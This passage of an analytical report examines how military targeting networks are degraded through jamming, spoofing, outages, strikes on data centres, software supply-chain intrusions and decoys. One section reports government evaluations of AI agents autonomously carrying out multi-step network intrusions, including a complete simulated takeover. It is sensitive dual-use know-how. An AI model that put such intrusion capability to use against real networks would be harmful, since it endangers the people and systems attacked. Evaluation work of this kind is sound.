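| Two steps at 50%, no second routes | 20% |
| All six steps at 80% | 26% |

The last row supports the Chinese preference for attacking every part of a system at once. Lowering the success rate of every step to 80 per cent reduces the overall chance of success more than halving the rate of one step, and the drop at any single step would not look very alarming to the people working on it.

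The benefit of a second route depends on how independent it is of the first, and independence is hard to achieve. Two radios may run off the same generator, or one jammer may cover both their frequencies. Two satellite services may pass through the same ground station. Even routes with nothing in common can fail together if the second cannot carry the extra traffic when the first goes down. In the fourth row of the table, a common cause determines half of the time whether both routes work or both fail, and the routes are independent the rest of the time. The second route therefore provides half the benefit it would if the two were always independent.

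These percentages are only illustrative, and a real staff can try again. If each attempt has a 39 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is about 62 per cent. But a second attempt takes time, and a moving target may be gone by then.

A force can lose its target through delay alone, even when every step succeeds. Suppose the truck-mounted launcher from the earlier example is driving at 50 kilometres an hour. Jamming forces the drone crew to send its report by a slower route, so it arrives accurate but three minutes late. The truck may now be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of the reported position, a circle of about 20 square kilometres. With a one-minute delay, the circle would have covered only about two square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Roads narrow the search, and a parked launcher would still be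 at the reported position. But if the launcher is moving, slowing the link may protect it as well as cutting the link would.

### Jamming and false navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time stamps in signals from several satellites. *Jamming* overpowers those signals with noise. *Spoofing* sends imitations that the receiver accepts as genuine (Lin, 2025, *Electronic Warfare and Crisis Stability in the US-China Gray-Zone Competition*). Jamming is easy because the real signals are weak. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so a jammer 20 kilometres from the receiver is a thousand times closer. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so each watt from the jammer arrives about a million times stronger than a watt from a satellite.

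Spoofing, a form of deception, attacks the same signal as jamming and can do more damage. A drone that loses its satellite signal can warn its crew, but one that receives a false signal may report a launcher 500 metres from its true position, and the software will map it there. False time stamps can also upset the clocks that software uses to match sightings from different sensors. Lin adds that both kinds of interference can resemble equipment faults or solar weather, so the victim may lose time working out whether an attack has begun.

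The best-known case is from Ukraine and involves Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS and an *inertial* unit, which estimates position by measuring the shell's own movements. The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing. In the US Army's operational test, the shell landed within 10 metres of the aim point and showed 97 per cent reliability, according to DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's testing office. The reliability figure measures whether the shell functioned properly, not whether it could hit a target through Russian jamming.

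The shells did well in Ukraine until Russian forces adapted, according to two confidential Ukrainian reports described in a New York Times article carried by The Japan Times (2024). Kyiv Post's figures cover nearly 3,000 shells fired from M777 howitzers on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, and the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. The hit rate fell about ninefold while the cost rose only about sixfold, so the figures do not quite fit together. The Ukrainian authorities also warned that the data for the later months were incomplete.

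*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), made to the US Congress, says instead that the shell's success rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in only six weeks. It credits its Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute. Jamming may have reached some parts of the front earlier than others. One artillery commander in the Donetsk region said that his unit had given up on the shells in early 2023. The evidence therefore supports the size of the fall fairly well, but not its speed.

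Jamming may not fully explain why Excalibur became less effective. Kyiv Post points out that crews may have skipped some of the lengthy programming the shell requires, that the drones locating the targets may have supplied poor coordinates, and that nobody has said what counted as a hit. Some foreign munitions that don't use GPS also became less effective, for unknown reasons. Ukrainian gunners stopped firing Excalibur and went back to ordinary shells, which took more rounds for each target.

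Air-dropped bombs had similar trouble. Ukraine began using JDAMs, ordinary bombs fitted with a guidance kit, in February 2023. Within weeks they were missing by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. The US Air Force says that half of these bombs should land within 5 metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it, so losing the signal alone doesn't explain the worst misses. The bombs may have steered by false signals, or Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft may have given them a poor starting position. Even a small error can ruin a shot. A Ukrainian official said that a rocket fired at a pontoon bridge from HIMARS, the American rocket launcher, lands in the water if it is 10 metres off.

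### Losing the data link

In the early hours of 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe went offline. They used KA-SAT, a satellite belonging to the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes a flood of malicious traffic that began at about 03:02 UTC and made it hard for modems to stay connected. Over about 45 minutes, starting soon after 04:15, large numbers of modems dropped off the network because attackers had broken into its management system and overwritten data in the modems' memory. The satellite was unharmed, and Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used the normal update process. An official of the American National Security Agency and Viasat's security chief later described the flood and the overwriting as separate incidents, in The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack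 was two incidents*.

Most of the previously active modems in Ukraine went down. Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days, but affected customers took longer to reconnect. Some modems recovered after an over-the-air update. For the rest, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors by 30 March because this was quicker than repairing them. A technician could have restored each modem with a factory reset, but this would have been little help to a front-line unit on the first morning of a war.

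What Ukraine's forces lost is less clear. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, Steinbrecher's collection of material for lawyers, lists a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" and a Washington Post report in which American officials blamed the Russian military. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly. The Ukrainian official and Viasat could both be right if Ukrainian agencies had bought ordinary broadband through a distributor. The unaffected customers used the same satellite as the others, so what protected them was the separate management of their part of the network on the ground.

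Ukraine's forces came to depend on another commercial network, SpaceX's Starlink, which proved resistant to jamming and espionage. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. On 24 July 2025, at 22:41 local time, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. Service returned nearly two and a half hours later. A failure in SpaceX's own software, not Russian action, caused the outage, according to the Reuters report *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Arab News, 2025).

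Brovdi said that units flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. One drone commander told Reuters that his unit had postponed several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system brings together video from thousands of drone crews, said that relying on cloud services to command units is a "huge risk". He said that when the internet connection is lost, the ability to fight is "practically gone". That seems to overstate the effect of this outage, since missions continued, but he was describing the part of the force that depends most on shared video. No one has published a count of the targets missed that night.

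Starlink later went down again along the whole front at 07:28, and service gradually returned by 08:02, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations for second time*. Brovdi had called for more varied means of communication after the July outage. Without them, a force's operations can be interrupted by its supplier's software faults.

A supplier can also cut service on purpose. Reuters reported that in 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. This makes commercial networks hard to include in a military plan, because even a network that resists enemy jamming may not stay available. According to Ukrainian officials, Russian troops also use Starlink widely, so a global outage may hurt both sides, while a targeted cut would affect only one.

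### Destroying sensors

During the 2026 war, Iran attacked the physical parts of its opponents' networks. Iran and its allied groups targeted radars in at least seven Middle Eastern countries, according to an imagery analysis by ABC News (2026). They damaged a large early warning radar in Qatar and several AN/TPY-2 radars, which guide the THAAD missile defence system. Bordeaux and Mezzofiore of CNN found that one AN/TPY-2, in Jordan, was apparently destroyed in the first days of the war. The two journalists also found damage to radar buildings at two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but could not tell whether the equipment inside had survived.

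Iran also hit communications links and aircraft. The Space Review published satellite imagery showing destroyed high-capacity satellite communications terminals at the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. Photographs in TWZ's *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike* (2026) appear to show that a 27 March attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia destroyed an E-3, which carries a large surveillance radar.

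Even so, air defences over the Gulf kept working. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 11, 2026* (2026) that the share of ballistic missiles intercepted had not changed significantly, and that Iran had not weakened the defences enough to get its missiles through reliably. Other sensors may have covered the gaps. However, interception rates are a poor measure of how much redundancy is left. If any of three independent routes can complete a step, and each is 95 per cent reliable, the step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time. Losing one route lowers that to 99.75 per cent, a drop nobody would notice in combat, and losing a second lowers it to 95 per cent. The assessment also predates the loss of the E-3 by more than two weeks.

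### Losing data centres and power

Iranian drones also hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at a UAE site, leading to a temporary power shutdown, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. By late on 2 March it had confirmed direct hits on two UAE data centres and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a drone that landed nearby. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press article, that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that the water used on the fires did further damage.

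AWS divides each region into at least three *availability zones* so that others can take over when one fails. Each zone is a group of one or more data centres, physically separate from the other zones but within 100 kilometres of them to keep the links fast. That separation protects against a fire or a flood, but not against a campaign of drone strikes. In the UAE, the attacks impaired two of the three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, concludes that the standard approach to redundancy failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

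On 30 April, AWS expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to data held only in one of the UAE zones. AWS said the damage had exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand". Reuters reported both statements in *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, published by The Times of Israel.

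In March, after the first strike, AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move their work elsewhere. The region stayed available until a second zone went down in April, and most customers had moved by then. Those who had stayed needed remote backups, because AWS could no longer recover their data. A military user could not count on having weeks between the first strike and the second to move its work.

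The reported effects were civilian and included disruption to some banks. The US military uses AWS for some of its computing but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. American targeting clearly continued, since officials claim thousands of strikes. The case shows that data centres are now targets in war and that a large one can stay out of action for longer than many campaigns last, but not that hitting them stops a modern force from finding targets.

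### What the countermeasures can do

The first defence against jamming is an antenna with several elements. The receiver compares how a signal arrives at each element and can then reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. If this weakens the jamming a thousandfold, the jammer's range shrinks by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. A jammer that had blocked receivers 30 kilometres away would then have to come within about one kilometre. The antenna can suppress jamming from only a limited number of directions, so several jammers spread around a target can still overwhelm it. A 155-millimetre shell also has little room for extra elements. Encrypted military signals make spoofing harder, but the weapon needs access to them. Western aircraft can give a bomb this access before release, but Kyiv Post could not establish whether Ukraine's MiG-29s and Su-27s can.

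Navigating without satellites avoids the problem but is less accurate. Inertial guidance needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate over time. The Air Force's 30-metre accuracy figure for JDAM applies to flights of up to 100 seconds after a good handover from the aircraft. That may be accurate enough to hit an ammunition depot, but not a single truck. A drone that flies for hours needs something to correct the drift. Britain's Storm Shadow missile compares the ground below with stored terrain data, which makes it less vulnerable to GPS jamming. This method has little to compare over the sea or a flat plain. Crews who still have the skill can also navigate manually with a map and compass.

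A force can also attack the jammers, since they have to transmit to work. Ukraine has destroyed Russian jamming equipment, notably in Crimea, and the United States planned to supply JDAMs with seekers that home in on GPS jammers. The threat of attack may force Russian crews to switch off their jammers or keep moving them.

Improved equipment soon loses its advantage. Patt told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement, and that a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks. He also said that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieve about 50 per cent "efficiency", while units that wait for a company to do it struggle to reach 20. His testimony doesn't define efficiency, and units with their own programmers are probably better in other ways too. Patt also gave these figures while arguing for faster software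 updates. Even so, if an enemy can adapt within weeks, a supplier that takes months to respond can't keep up.

Data links need several routes that are unlikely to fail together, and Dahm recommends significant redundancy across American sensors and networks. In July 2025, having a second Starlink terminal didn't help, because the fault was in the network both terminals shared. A useful second route has a different supplier, uses different frequencies and ground equipment, and doesn't need the internet if the first one does. It will often be slower, but a force that has practised sending short messages over it can still send orders if it loses the main link and the video it carried.

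*Forward computing* means running the software on machines that travel with the unit instead of in a distant data centre, so the link has less data to carry. Suppose a drone's video needs four megabits a second and jamming cuts the link to a hundredth of that. The video stops, but if a computer beside the drone crew has already found the launcher, a 1,000-character report can still be sent in a fifth of a second. Forward computing is a way to achieve *graceful degradation*, a design in which losing one part reduces performance without stopping the whole system. After the Starlink outage, Dmitriev asked for something similar, namely local systems that work without the internet.

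Local computers need generators, fuel and cooling, and an enemy can find and hit them as it would a vehicle. They can usually run only smaller models. A cut-off unit also works from its last copy of the shared data, which may lack a new no-strike entry or show a battery at a position it has since left. Two units that have lost contact may both fire at the same launcher, or neither may fire because each expects the other to.

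Operators of large data centres can disperse and harden them or move the work elsewhere. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and considered spreading out the facilities, putting them underground and making them blast-resistant. Moving the work to another region, as AWS's customers did, protects the computing but makes users depend more on long-distance links, which an enemy can also cut. A force that moves its servers a thousand kilometres from the front would still want some computing near the front.

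Lin argues that the Pentagon should require proof that automated systems work with degraded and ambiguous information. She also wants exercises to measure performance over several rounds of disruption and adaptation, not only how quickly a system recovers. Lin wrote the paper as a graduate student and tested the idea on a scenario, not on equipment, but Excalibur's record supports it. The shell passed its operational test and did well in its first months in Ukraine, and lost most of its accuracy only after the Russians had time to study it.

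## Breaking into targeting software and its supply chain

An intrusion into targeting software can take months to prepare and needs an opening, such as a stolen password, a flaw in the code or a supplier with weaker security than its customer. The intruder can work from another continent and in peacetime. Unlike jamming or a missile strike, an intrusion may leave every screen working, and the victim may never notice it.

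### What an intruder can do

An intruder who can read the data in targeting software but not change it is still dangerous, because the software holds the positions of friendly batteries, the targets a staff cares about most and the areas its sensors are watching. If an enemy sees the launcher from the earlier example appear on the target list, the crew can drive it away before the strike, and the staff will probably blame bad luck. The enemy may also learn the position of the battery that was about to fire, which could be worth more than the launcher.

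An intruder who can write to the targeting database can move a friendly battery on the map, mark a working launcher as destroyed or delete a clinic from the no-strike list. Tampering much earlier, with the data used to train a recognition model, does similar harm. An intruder can also disable systems by erasing data, locking users out or overwriting the memory of equipment, as the attackers did with Viasat's modems.

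An intruder can also wait before attacking. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, warned in his annual report for 2014 that determined attackers could probably get a foothold in most of the department's networks and degrade important missions when they chose to. Being able to choose the moment suits system destruction warfare, which depends on many attacks arriving together. But a software update, a changed password or a routine inspection can cut off access at any time, so an intruder who saves it for the first day of a war may have lost it by then.

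Altered data can do more damage than a stoppage because the staff see nothing wrong and keep firing. Spoofing can be worse than jamming for the same reason. Suppose an intruder changes 20 of the 2,000 records in a targeting database. Most strikes still go well, and the first failures look like ordinary mistakes. Even after the staff discover the tampering, they don't know which records are false. At five minutes a record, checking all 2,000 would take one person about 167 hours, or seven people about 24 hours each. Restoring a backup helps only if the staff know that the copy is older than the intrusion.

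Altering data convincingly is also harder than shutting the system down. The intruder has to know what a plausible record looks like, and other evidence may contradict the false one. For example, a battery's crew knows where the battery is, and a drone may fly over a launcher recorded as destroyed. A blackout in the first hour of an assault could easily do more harm than 20 wrong records. Altered data is most dangerous where nobody checks it independently, as when a fire-control computer accepts coordinates that no person has read.

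### The US Army's new command platform

The best-documented example of such openings is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the platform on which the US Army is putting much of a division's data. In 2025 Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said it had the platform working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. It also said that soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, used the new software to fire 26 live missions from M777 howitzers, while crews using the old system struggled with delays.

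On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". Breaking Defense obtained the memo first, and a Reuters account followed in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. Chiulli's findings concerned three basic controls:

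- Access: any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
- Logging: the platform kept no record of what users did with classified information.
- Outside code: it hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

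Together, these faults let an intruder enter through a flaw in one application, reach everything else because access isn't controlled, and go unnoticed because there are no logs. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might well gain "persistent undetectable access". He also blamed haste. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes him describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

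The vulnerability counts don't show how many of the weaknesses are serious. Scanning tools flag many that an attacker could never reach, so 200 items awaiting assessment may contain a handful of serious ones or dozens. Chiulli was also describing an early prototype, and he reported a likelihood of intrusion, not an actual intrusion.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army to rank and reduce the vulnerabilities. Palantir said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the main criticism, which was about the combined system. A component with no vulnerabilities of its own is still exposed if everyone with an account can open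 it. Anduril and the Army had a better answer, since a security review of a prototype is supposed to find such faults before soldiers depend on it. But all three had a stake in the programme, and their published replies included no test results.

In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used the platform in an exercise that included cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The Army gave no results for the cyber part. In June the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for the whole programme, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners. A common layer gives the Army one place to enforce its access rules, but a flaw in it would affect every division that uses it.

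In July the division fought a simulated battle with NGC2 across the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. By then the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Officials said that, in sharp contrast to what the memo described, every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. The Army had turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with what Chiulli found in September.

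Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, one of the division's command-and-control staff, told Axios that during "recent testing" the new monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into whether someone had compromised it. Axios doesn't report the date or what the investigators concluded, so the tools may have caught a real attack, an attack staged for the test or an ordinary bug. The case shows that the platform can now detect and contain odd behaviour, which is progress on a system whose users the Army could not monitor the year before. It doesn't show how often the tools miss an intruder who behaves normally.

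On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force, starting with I Corps headquarters later in the year. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, calls the platform "functional but not optimized". The Army has asked for $4 billion to continue the work in fiscal 2027.

### Earlier official tests

The faults in NGC2 resembled those found in earlier weapon systems. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed tests of weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. The Pentagon's testers had routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly every system then under development. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities that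 testers had reported earlier.

GAO's more worrying examples involve operators who failed to notice attacks. One test team repeatedly rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system had a working intrusion detector, but users had learned to ignore its warning light because it was always red. Some programme officials dismissed such results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known vulnerabilities were probably only a fraction of the total because the tests were limited in time and scope.

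The contracts were part of the cause. GAO found in a 2021 follow-up report that three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. Suppliers have little reason to spend money on protection that their contracts don't require. These audits are too old to show how secure today's weapons are, and the Pentagon has since issued more guidance. Still, they suggest that Chiulli was describing a recurring problem, not only the impatience of two Silicon Valley companies.

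### The false update at Quantum Systems

Scanning outside code is meant to guard against careless suppliers, but even a careful supplier can deliver malicious code if an intruder has broken into its network.

In late October 2026 Quantum Systems, a German drone maker based near Munich, discovered that this had happened to it. The company makes the Vector reconnaissance drone, which Ukraine uses and which the German armed forces (Bundeswehr) call the Falke. *Marktverfügbare Drohnen für die Bundeswehr*, from the German procurement office BAAINBw, describes an order for the army's special forces of 14 systems that can scout up to 30 kilometres away and fly for up to three hours. Crews plan the flights with QBase, Quantum Systems' ground-control and mission-planning software.

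The German magazine Der Spiegel reported that intruders had entered the company's network and put malicious code disguised as a QBase update on an internal server. The server then sent the code to the Bundeswehr and other customers. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*, which draws on Der Spiegel's report, adds that the code might have let outsiders send instructions to the infected installations. The code did not reach the drones.

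Inspectors noticed the false update because it was not on the schedule, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona*. TechRadar reports that security checks on the customers' systems found it, while TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* reports that the alarm went off inside the company. TecnoAndroid adds that it is unclear how many customers installed the update. In each account, the check worked only after the file had left the company, and it might have missed a false update that arrived when customers were expecting a real one.

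The Bundeswehr then temporarily grounded all its Quantum Systems drones. Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina* reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times this was a precaution and that it kept the company out of a recent exercise with the army. The German defence ministry would not discuss the readiness of its equipment, so the account of the suspension comes from press reports, not an official statement.

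Quantum Systems published its own account on 12 November. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Хакеры проникли в сети Quantum Systems*, the company said it had found "an active cyberattack by hostile actors", contained it with the authorities' help and concluded that users faced no risk in operating its drones. It also said the fleet was operational. These assurances cover flying the drones, but not what the code may have read on customers' servers, where a planning system could hold routes, launch points and areas of interest. It is also unclear whether the attack affected the company's work in Ukraine, where it has more than 200 employees.

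Germany's military counterintelligence, domestic intelligence and information security agencies joined the investigation. A public prosecutor has since opened another, according to dpa's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum*. Neither the company nor the investigators have publicly named a culprit. The company believes attackers chose it because it supports Ukraine, which would point towards Russia but doesn't prove Russian involvement.

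The intruders caused a fleet to be grounded without touching an aircraft, whether or not that was their aim. The Bundeswehr was at peace and could wait for the experts. A Ukrainian brigade that received the same warning would have to choose between flying with software it distrusted and losing its view of the front. An attacker who wants a force to stop using its drones may therefore gain something even from a failed attack, if the victim discovers it.

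Intruders have used update channels this way before. In 2017 a false update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries. In 2019 and 2020 Russian spies broke into the software company SolarWinds and used an update to reach the well-guarded agency that maintains America's nuclear stockpile. Smaller suppliers are often easier to enter. Hollingworth reports in *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’* that the Australian company CubePilot, which makes hardware and embedded software for drones, took some systems offline in July 2026 during what its chief executive called a "security incident". TecnoAndroid describes the incident as a hijacking of the company's internet addresses, which could in principle deliver false updates, though nobody has confirmed that it did.

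### The Ukrainian artillery application

The best-known claim that malware in targeting software led to deaths on the battlefield is also the most disputed. It concerns an Android app that Yaroslav Sherstuk, a Ukrainian artillery officer, wrote to calculate firing data for the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer. The app reportedly cut the calculation time from minutes to under 15 seconds, and Sherstuk said about 9,000 soldiers used it.

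In *Use of Fancy Bear Android Malware in Tracking of Ukrainian Field Artillery Units* (2016), the American security company CrowdStrike reported an infected copy of the application, which it said had circulated on Ukrainian military forums since late 2014. It linked the malware to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The malware could collect a phone's communications and rough location, which CrowdStrike thought could have helped Russian forces find the guns. To support this, it cited figures suggesting that Ukraine had lost more than 80 per cent of its D-30s, a higher share than any other artillery piece.

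In March 2017 CrowdStrike revised its loss estimate to between 15 and 20 per cent. It had taken the original figure from a pro-Russian blogger's reading of data published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research institute. The institute said that its lower count of howitzers partly reflected a reassessment and a transfer of guns to other units, not combat losses on that scale. Ukraine's defence ministry also denied that it had lost guns in such numbers or for that reason. Sherstuk rejected the whole account and said he personally controlled who could activate the application.

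The remaining evidence is a malware sample and a plausible use for it. A rough location from mobile phone masts could tell a drone crew which wood to search, but it was not precise enough by itself to aim a shell at a gun. Russian forces could also find guns with drones and counter-battery radars, and nobody has publicly tied an infected phone to a particular strike. The case is poor evidence of how many guns an intrusion can help destroy, but it does show how vulnerable software can be when soldiers share it on forums and run it on their own phones.

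### How AI changes the attacker's speed

To break into a network, an intruder usually has to find a way in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out which one matters. Until recently, each step needed a skilled person. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much of such an attack AI can carry out alone. It used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. With a fixed amount of computing, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. The best single run reached step 22, covering roughly six of the 14 hours AISI estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack.

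Using ten times as much computing power also improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the person running the model needed no extra skill. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, three attempts give about a 66 per cent chance that at least one works.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which was true in the simulation because nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. In a defended network, a failed first attempt may alert defenders, who could then stop the next one. AISI said it could not tell from these results whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Models also did much worse on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, where the recent models in the 2026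 paper completed an average of fewer than 1.5 of its seven steps. Military networks also often run unusual software, and some are not connected to the internet.

The results bear more directly on suppliers. The intruders at Quantum Systems started in a corporate network, and many firms that write military software are too small to pay for a round-the-clock security team. Faster attacks would also shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, which would hurt a force that has to test each repair before sending it to units in the field. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own code, but they still have to repair every copy, because an intruder can get in through a single unrepaired one.

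### What the defences can do

Continuous scanning suits software that changes every week. Ellis told Axios that taking the finished platform apart to scan it "would take forever". Scanners are good at finding known flaws and badly configured software, but worse at recognising a new flaw or hostile code from a trusted vendor. The risk also grows with the number of vendors. If each of 60 vendors had a one per cent chance of a serious compromise in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 45 per cent. Halving each vendor's risk would lower this to 26 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a force with so many suppliers should plan for a hostile update as well as try to prevent one.

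Access control limits what such an update, or a stolen account, can reach. If a logistics clerk's account gives access to ammunition stocks but not the target list, an intruder who steals it would need another break-in to see the target list. Strict rules can slow down the people they protect. An earlier version of NGC2's tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once, with further checks in the background. This was probably wise, since soldiers tend to find ways around controls that are too burdensome. But the single login also makes a captured tablet more useful to the enemy until someone cuts off its access.

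Logging limits the damage after a break-in, though it does little to keep an intruder out. If the logs show that a stolen account changed 40 records between two and four in the morning, the staff can check those 40 in a little over three hours instead of spending 167 hours on the whole database. The logs have to be stored where the intruder can't edit them, and someone has to read them. Staff stop paying attention when warnings come too often, as with the permanently red warning light GAO described.

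Isolation stops a compromise from spreading, and it worked in both recent cases: the NGC2 tools cut off one application, and the false QBase update got no further than the servers. But a platform such as NGC2 is useful because its parts share data, so every barrier between them removes some of that benefit. Automatic quarantine can also cut off a healthy application. If each of 40 applications had a one per cent chance of a false alarm on any day, the software would wrongly isolate about four applications over ten days of fighting. Losing a weather display for an hour would hardly matter, but losing the tool that matches weapons to targets during an attack would have the same effect as successful jamming. An enemy who learned how to trigger the alarm could cause that loss on purpose. A force therefore has to decide before the battle which applications the software may isolate by itself and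 which it may isolate only with an officer's approval.

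## Deceiving sensors and recognition models

An enemy who can't get into the targeting software can still control part of what its sensors record. A wooden launcher in a field, or a pattern printed on a truck's roof, enters the system as genuine data over links that work properly. False navigation signals corrupt position data in the same way. A good decoy can mislead both a person and a recognition model. Other tricks work only on the model, and a person looking at the same picture would still recognise the target.

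### Decoys and false signals

In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden decoys of American rocket launchers to draw Russian fire. The decoys could look exactly like real launchers when seen from a drone. Russian drones sent the decoys' locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official said that the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibrs in a few weeks and that Ukraine was building more.

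That count comes from one anonymous official whose side benefited from the story, though some indirect evidence supports it. An American diplomat said that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent. The Pentagon, which had sent 16, said it could account for all of them. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War thought that strikes on decoys might well explain part of the gap, although Russia also often exaggerates.

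A decoy that draws a strike wastes an enemy missile, and it also corrupts the damage assessment if staff record it as a destroyed launcher. The Post does not mention recognition software, so the case shows that decoys fooled drone crews and planners, but not that they would fool AI. A recognition model would have had the same images, and would probably have been worse at predicting whether a real battery would park there.

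A decoy has to be designed for the sensor that will observe it. A fake launcher made of wood and paint may fool an ordinary camera, but a thermal camera would show that it has no warm engine. Some decoys therefore produce false emissions. *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) reports that Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missiles released devices that transmitted radio signals to confuse radars and gave off heat to attract interceptors.

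Better analysis makes decoys more expensive. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, because an adversary's algorithms would discount it immediately. He wanted decoys that also imitate an aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the routine activity around it. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes his remarks.

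### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 showed tyres lying on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported that bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

The most likely explanation for the tyres is that they disrupt image matching by missiles. Near the end of its flight, a Storm Shadow missile takes infrared pictures of the scene and compares them with a library loaded before launch. Radio jamming does not affect this sensor. Tyres change the aircraft's outline and surface, and they work if they make the match poor enough for the missile to reject it, even if the aircraft doesn't look like anything else.

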